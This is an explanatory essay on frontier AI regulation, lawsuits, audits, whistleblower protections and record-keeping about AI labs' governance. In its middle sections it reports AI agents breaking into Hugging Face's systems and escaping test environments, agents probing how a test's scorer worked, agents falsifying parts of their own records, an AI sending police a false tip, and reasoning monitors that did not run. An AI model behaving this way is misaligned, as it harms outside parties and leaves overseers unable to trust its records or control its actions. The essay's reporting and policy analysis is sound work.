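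New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and copies much of SB 53. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes several differences, most of which give officials more information. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules about what they must report or publish. A privately held developer must also tell the office who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years. This could give New York a list of OpenAI's largest shareholders before the company publishes an S-1.

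The public may not see that list of owners. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) requires the office to publish the names of companies that have filed ownership statements, not the names of their owners. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day. Lawmakers first set maximum penalties for more serious violations at $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they later cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

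The EU AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that the European Commission can demand. Those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice, under which they give the Commission their full safety framework and a risk report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code also calls for outside evaluators, unless a company shows that the model is similar to one already found safe or that it couldn't find qualified evaluators.

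Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
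| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Framework; a report with each new model | The same, plus a list of companies that filed ownership statements | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of the framework and risk reports |
| What only officials see | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | The same, plus large owners of private companies | Technical documents; full frameworks, risk reports and incident reports |
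| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to check | Attorney general can investigate and sue | Attorney general can sue; new office can demand more reports | Commission can demand documents and test models |

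The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute, so it took in the equivalent of California's maximum fine every eight minutes. Under the EU rule, a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue could owe $900 million. But in California a proven violation could also lead to bad publicity and private lawsuits, which may worry a company more than the fine.

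### What the official inquiries have established

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company on November 16, 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. He makes these allegations "based on information and belief", the usual wording for claims a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. No court had ruled on them by early December.

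OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirm that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The admission supports the claim that monitoring was inadequate. It doesn't prove that OpenAI knew the tests were unsafe or deceived anyone, and those claims matter most to the fraud part of the case.

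The figure of more than 80 incidents is probably accurate, because OpenAI could easily contradict it if it were wrong. But "lost control" may be Bonta's description rather than OpenAI's. The incidents could range from an agent reaching a website it should not have to an attack on another company.

The complaint also shows how little a regulator may get. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later, complaining that OpenAI had mostly sent blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singled it out for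 a problem every major lab had found. The 2025 restructuring agreement also entitles Bonta's office to regular meetings with OpenAI's executives, but a lawsuit, unlike the meetings, allows a judge to order the company to produce documents.

Bonta relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. The complaint's cover doesn't list SB 53, though an unfair-competition claim can be based on violations of other laws. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

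Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, so private plaintiffs are suing under another California law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a report of a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's law against unauthorized computer access.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is at an earlier stage. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding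 AI safety probe* (2026). The agency has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and it may close the inquiry without publishing what it collected.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had already disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems, so the main dispute may be about the law. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission's new powers won't cover some of the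 riskiest things a lab does.

### What access added to OpenAI's account

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the day OpenAI released its own report.

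They mainly gained access to the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face, which could examine the intrusion only from its own side, concluded that the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR's team had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because securing the answers would not have removed that motive.

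Access also let the investigators check whether OpenAI had given them enough records. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to favor agents that joined the attack. METR's team noted the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records chosen by a much simpler search. The team then took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI had left out the agents behind a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. METR concluded that the records it received covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages.

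This is a good test, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the records. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 7% of the records, apparently as small experiments. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR warns that these agents made errors and that it probably didn't catch them all.

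OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates to be investigated and agreed to seven questions, including one it had added about whether the test's design contributed to the agents' behavior. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the causes in training and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope, as was checking OpenAI's own report, which METR didn't see before publication. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

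METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR acknowledges that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings. This pressure is a serious weakness of voluntary access, and readers know about it only because METR disclosed it.

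One commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report criticized OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted a law requiring companies to grant it after serious incidents. METR has proposed deeper investigations that would trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge the company's fixes. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

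### How an outside audit would work

METR's team was reconstructing an event, whereas an auditor compares what a company did with a standard. For example, outsiders have been unable to determine whether Google tested its February 2026 Deep Think update before releasing it. The standard here would be the clause in Google's framework about when to repeat a risk assessment. An auditor with access to Google's test logs and release records might settle the question in a few days.

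The auditor must also be able to report unwelcome findings. Companies pay for their own financial audits, but at a listed American company a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and a federally supervised board inspects the auditor's work. AI auditing has no such system yet. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, points out that AI companies often pay their evaluators for other testing and hire away the evaluators' staff. Nguyen proposes that the companies fund evaluators through an independent grantmaker.

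Finally, the auditor publishes a signed opinion. Financial auditors give one of four: the accounts are sound, they are sound with stated exceptions, they are unsound, or the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to tell. The last would be especially useful in audits of AI labs, because it would show the public that a company had withheld something important.

According to Nguyen, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish without editorial control, apart from limited redactions. Those terms would be better than the ones METR had in August, but the companies could withdraw them.

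The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, is trying to turn such arrangements into a profession, though it doesn't plan to do audits itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors would do brief tests and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, their evidence would be strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty. Under this scheme, readers would need to know an audit's level to judge what it means that a lab passed.

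### The White House commitments and the problem of weak standards

On September 29, 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would bring in outside auditors. Five were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Duball lists the sixth as xAI, while Reuters lists xAI's owner, SpaceX. Duball calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

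The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to have outsiders assess them, and to have an independent board committee review progress. The White House announced no way to enforce any of this, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House set deadlines on December 3. The companies must form internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, but the minimum standards for internal controls, which will determine what the auditors check, are not due until January 31, 2027.

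The government is also less hands-off than the word "voluntary" suggests. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent police a false tip about a homicide, the White House declared that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the White House's statement that the process is "not optional", but doesn't identify a law that would let the government punish a company for staying silent.

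The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing unnamed people, that the three companies are planning their own standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. It will apparently be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Gallagher objects that auditing achieves little "if the standards being audited against are hollow", and gives Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy SB 53, as the example. The objection applies even more strongly to a standards body run by the companies it covers. If that body required each lab to "consider" outside testing before a release, a lab could hold one meeting, decide against testing and still receive a clean audit opinion. The public might then trust the lab's model more than before the audit.

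That is a good reason to read the standard alongside the auditor's opinion, but not to wait for a perfect standard. Even an audit against a weak standard could confirm plain facts, such as the dates of tests, and a company's own promises are sometimes precise enough to check. The labs also know more about their models than anyone else, so a body that excluded them might write rules that don't work.

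Proposals differ on who should have the final say. Nguyen wants Congress to authorize a self-regulatory organization that could certify evaluators and enforce rules, with the Commerce Department responsible for it. Gallagher cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government decides what results it wants and licenses competing private regulators to work out the methods. Competition could produce better tests, but if labs could choose their regulator, they would have a reason to choose a lenient one, so the government would have to be willing to revoke licenses.

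### What employees can say

Employees may know about a broken promise long before an auditor does. According to Duball, the New York Times reported in September 2026, based on company emails it had seen, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored those concerns. Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable depends on this kind of evidence.

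For years OpenAI gave former employees a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and to keep the agreement itself secret, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he hadn't known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that included the provision and had his signature. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise. So the silence of people who left before then is weak evidence that they had no complaints.

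Meta has gone further and enforced such an agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Within days, Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator barring her from promoting it, based on a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement. The arbitrator didn't decide whether the book was true, and Meta calls it false and out of date. The dispute was mostly about Facebook, not AI safety, but an employee in Meta's AI group who signed a similar clause would have reason to take the clause seriously. Wynn-Williams still testified to a Senate subcommittee that April.

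In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it rated that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had done so only after the reports about its exit agreements.

SB 53 adds legal protection in California for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, or use contracts to stop them from reporting. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a firing or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

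These protections have two large gaps. An engineer on another team who happens to see a falsified test isn't covered, though California's general whistleblower law may help. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. The attorney general's public summaries, which begin in January 2027, will give only anonymous totals, so the public might never learn which lab had broken its framework, even if a tester proved it to an official.

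New York's law doesn't fill these gaps. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblowers. European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act, and they can protect someone who goes public after officials fail to act. But most of the leading labs' staff work in the United States.

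When Anthropic listed its shares, its employees gained the federal protection given to staff at listed companies who report that investors are being misled. An employee who knew that a safety claim in the prospectus was false could report it to the SEC under that protection. Even at private companies, an SEC rule forbids agreements that stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's old agreements had broken that rule.

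## How can the record of a changing company be kept accurate?

Facts that officials, auditors and employees add to the record can be out of date a month later. Anthropic has seven board seats and five trustee positions, and between February and October 2026 someone took or left one of these at least six times, or about once every seven weeks. In August, for example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Someone who checked the list of names only twice a year would have had it wrong most of the time.

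### How records go wrong

Statements about a company are often correct when published but later become outdated. The Information publishes a chart of the people with power at Anthropic, last updated on May 18, 2026, that lists Jay Kreps as a director. Kreps resigned four days later. The date helps readers judge how far to trust the list. But when editors update a page like this, they overwrite the old list, so the page can't show who was on the board a year earlier.

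Companies usually leave press releases unchanged, so statements in them can become outdated. When Anthropic announced Vas Narasimhan's appointment in April, it wrote that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". That sentence was still in the release in November, but it was true for 38 days, until Kreps left, so repeating it without the date is a mistake.

Partial corrections can make a page contradict itself. In mid-2026 the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston posted a summary of the trust's influence. It first suggested that the trust had elected Chris Liddell. After a reader commented, Kingston added that Anthropic was more likely counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as the trust's choice. But a later paragraph still listed Amodei among the directors elected by stockholders.

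Early descriptions also spread when writers copy them. Kingston noticed that Anthropic's page about the trust still described its majority in the future tense. On October 21, Kahn wrote that the trust could elect a growing share of the board "and eventually a majority", although he had correctly stated at the start of the article that it already had that power. The later sentence probably comes from Anthropic's 2023 account. A reader who found the same wording on the company's site and in Fortune might count one source as two.

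Writers also record announcements as completed events. The widely quoted size of Anthropic's offering, about $81 billion, comes from the November 18 announcement. The underwriters also exercised their full option to buy another 147 million shares, so the sale that closed two days later came to about $93.5 billion.

Finally, the people who keep the records run out of money or move on to other things, as when Stein-Perlman stopped updating AI Lab Watch in September 2025. The pages usually stay online and look the same as before.

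### Saving, comparing and citing

The first remedy is to save a dated copy of each page. The Wayback Machine will save a page on request and gives each copy a permanent address that includes the date and time. Copies are useful even for pages that nobody edits, because many disappear. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later.

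Web archives miss a lot. Their software generally can't log in, so it has trouble with subscriber-only articles and with sites like LinkedIn, where Kreps announced his resignation. Website owners can block it or ask for copies to be removed. It also visits most pages only occasionally. xAI removed a passage from a model card within two days of publishing it, and an archive that saved the page once every 30 days would have had about a 7% chance (2/30) of catching the original. If consecutive copies from March 1 and March 20 have different wording, the company could have made the change at any time in between.

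The next step is to compare the copies with a diff tool, a program that marks the differences between two texts. Menus and page numbers cause many false alarms, so the tool works best on plain text without them. Scanned documents cause false alarms too. In Anthropic's 2021 statement of purpose, as Willison (2026) quotes it, "AI" is spelled with a lowercase L, apparently because software misread the scan. A diff tool would mark this error as a change in the company's purpose, even though the real change is a few words away.

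The last step is to cite the document itself, with its version and date, rather than an article about it. This lets readers trace errors more easily and see when several articles rely on the same source. The document may still become unavailable, though. Willison used certificates from a Google Drive folder that Stein-Perlman had shared, and they would no longer be available there if Stein-Perlman deleted the folder. Anyone who relies on documents like these should keep a copy.

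### Two dates for every fact

Saved pages show what someone published on a given day. To show what was true on that day, a record also needs dates for the facts themselves. Database researchers distinguish two kinds of time. *Semantics of Time-Varying Information* (Jensen and Snodgrass, 1996) defines valid time as when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time as when it was current in the database. A database that stores both is bitemporal. Most early designs for databases with dated facts stored only valid time, according to *The TSQL2 Data Model* (Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo).

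Each entry in a bitemporal record has a valid time, when the fact was true, and a transaction time, when the database held the entry as current. Editors can revise the valid time when they learn more about the past, but they can't revise the transaction time, because what the database contained on a past date can't change. To correct an entry, an editor therefore keeps it, marks it as no longer current, and adds a new one.

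For a record of AI labs, the useful second date is when outsiders could first learn a fact, which may be well before a particular tracker enters it. Jensen and Snodgrass allow a database that copies a fact from another to keep the original transaction time alongside its own. A change to Anthropic's certificate, for instance, could have separate dates for when Delaware filed it, when somebody published it, and when the tracker recorded it.

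This table applies the idea to Anthropic's board and to the Class T shares through which the trust elects directors:

| Fact | True from | True until | Public from | How outsiders learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps holds one of the trust's seats | May 2024 | May 22, 2026 | May 2024 | Anthropic's announcement |
| That seat is vacant | May 22, 2026 | Still vacant on October 7, 2026 | May 22, 2026 | Kreps's LinkedIn post |
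| Liddell holds one of the trust's seats | February 13, 2026 | Still there on October 7, 2026 | Uncertain in mid-2026; inferred by October 7 | loops, by elimination |
| The trust holds 1,000 Class T shares | Before September 2026 | September 17, 2026 | Before September 2026 | Earlier certificates |
| The trust holds one Class T share | September 17, 2026 | No known end | By October 7, 2026 | loops, from the new certificate |

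With both sets of dates, anyone can ask two different questions about June 2026:

| Question | What was true in June 2026, on later evidence | What outsiders knew in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many directors were in office? | Six | Six, if they had seen Kreps's post; seven, if they relied on Anthropic's April announcement |
| Had the trust elected Liddell? | Yes, by loops's inference | Unclear; Anthropic (2026) named no one when it announced the appointment |
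| How many Class T shares did the trust hold? | 1,000 | 1,000, if they had the certificate |

The answers about Class T shares agree for June but not for late September. The trust held one share on September 18, but a tracker using the previous certificate would have listed 1,000 until someone ordered the new certificate.

Keeping the answers separate lets us judge people fairly. A writer who listed seven directors in June had missed a public post, but one who couldn't say who had elected Liddell had overlooked nothing public. The gap between the dates also measures how long the public had to wait. For Liddell's seat it was almost eight months, and even then the answer was inferred rather than disclosed. The gap measures only the public's wait, because some people always know more. Regulators, for example, already had Anthropic's confidential draft S-1 in June.

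An entry can also be made before the event it describes. Jensen and Snodgrass call such records predictive and give the example of payroll payments that a company sends to its bank before payday. The November 18 announcement that Anthropic's offering would close on November 20 was also predictive. The closing belonged in the record as "expected", with a reminder to check on November 20 whether it had happened.

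Entries with no end date are the riskiest. Jensen and Snodgrass give the example of an employee who has worked in the shipping department from Wednesday until "now". They point out that a table like this gives correct answers only if somebody always keeps it up to date. If the employee leaves and nobody updates the entry, it becomes false. For this reason, the table above has "still vacant on October 7, 2026" instead of "vacant".

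### Wikipedia and chatbots

Most people will look up a lab's structure on Wikipedia or ask a chatbot. No one appears to have published a test of how accurately either describes the labs' current ownership and boards, so the evidence is indirect.

Wikipedia stores every version of every article at a permanent address. This records transaction time but not valid time, so readers can see exactly what an article contained in June 2026 but not whether it was right. Wikipedia's rules also favor published secondary sources and discourage editors from drawing their own conclusions from primary documents. This keeps out many unfounded claims, but it also makes a blogger's careful reading of a certificate harder to use than a newspaper's repetition of a company's old description. Wikidata, a sister project, comes closer to bitemporal recording, since editors can add start and end dates to a statement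 and the site keeps every edit.

The nearest evidence on chatbots is about news. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem, such as outdated information, in 20%. Some of the assistants still named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him on his death. Today's models are much better, so their error rates are probably lower. But better reasoning doesn't help a model answer from memory about events after its training, and a model that searches the web may find a page written in the wrong tense, just as a human writer may.

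Chatbots are more useful for finding documents. When Willison asked Claude about Anthropic's mission, it searched and found Stein-Perlman's folder of certificates. Asking a chatbot for the document and its date, then reading the document, avoids most of the risk.

### Longterm Wiki

Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk written largely with Claude, tried to automate the checking with software that compared individual claims with their sources and published the results. One claim was that changing Anthropic's trust had required "75% of voting power". On May 18, 2026, a small Anthropic model called Haiku 4.5 checked this against the source and rated it only partly supported. The stated reasons were that 75% was one of two alternative routes and that the calculation left out some classes of stock. Longterm Wiki published this verdict under the claim.

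In April, Longterm Wiki listed Liddell's appointment as an event in the trust's history. The software's check confirmed the appointment but found nothing in the source to show that the trust, rather than the stockholders, had made it. Reporting that uncertainty was better than guessing who had appointed him.

But the Liddell check took place on April 7, one week before Anthropic announced that the trust had chosen a majority of the board. The announcement was new evidence about Liddell's seat, and the entry shows no second check. Software that compares a claim with its source also can't detect whether the source is still true. The claim that the trust's directors "now make up a majority" would pass today because it matches Anthropic's announcement exactly.

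The site now carries a notice that nobody has actively maintained it since May 2026, so it doesn't cover Kreps's resignation soon afterward, the Class T split or the public S-1. Its best entries are still as accurate as they were in May because they are dated. The 75% entry, for example, has a start date of September 2023 and an end date of November 2025. Undated entries gradually become wrong as the company changes. Volunteers who can't promise years of upkeep can therefore still produce a lasting history if they put an end date or a "last checked" date on every entry.

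### What companies could do

Companies could prevent many of these errors with little effort. Most usefully, they could keep every old version of a policy or governance page at its own permanent address, with the dates it took effect and was replaced. The SEC's EDGAR database already works this way. It keeps Anthropic's original S-1 and the third amendment as separate dated documents, so the company can't quietly replace one with the other.

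A complete change log with the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change would also help. Keeping old versions public is more important, though, because companies have left changes out of their own summaries, and anyone with both versions can make a log. A company might worry that people will mistake an old policy for the current one, but a notice at the top of the page would prevent that. It might also prefer not to display promises it has withdrawn, but critics will save copies anyway, so removing old versions would mainly make them harder for everyone else to find.

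Careful wording also keeps a record accurate for longer. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that the trust's directors "will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. That describes a right, and it stays true when a seat is empty, unlike the April sentence about who was on the board. Companies could also name the body that elected each new director and announce departures as prominently as arrivals. Anthropic could start by adding the date of the last change to its page about the trust and describing the majority there in the present tense.
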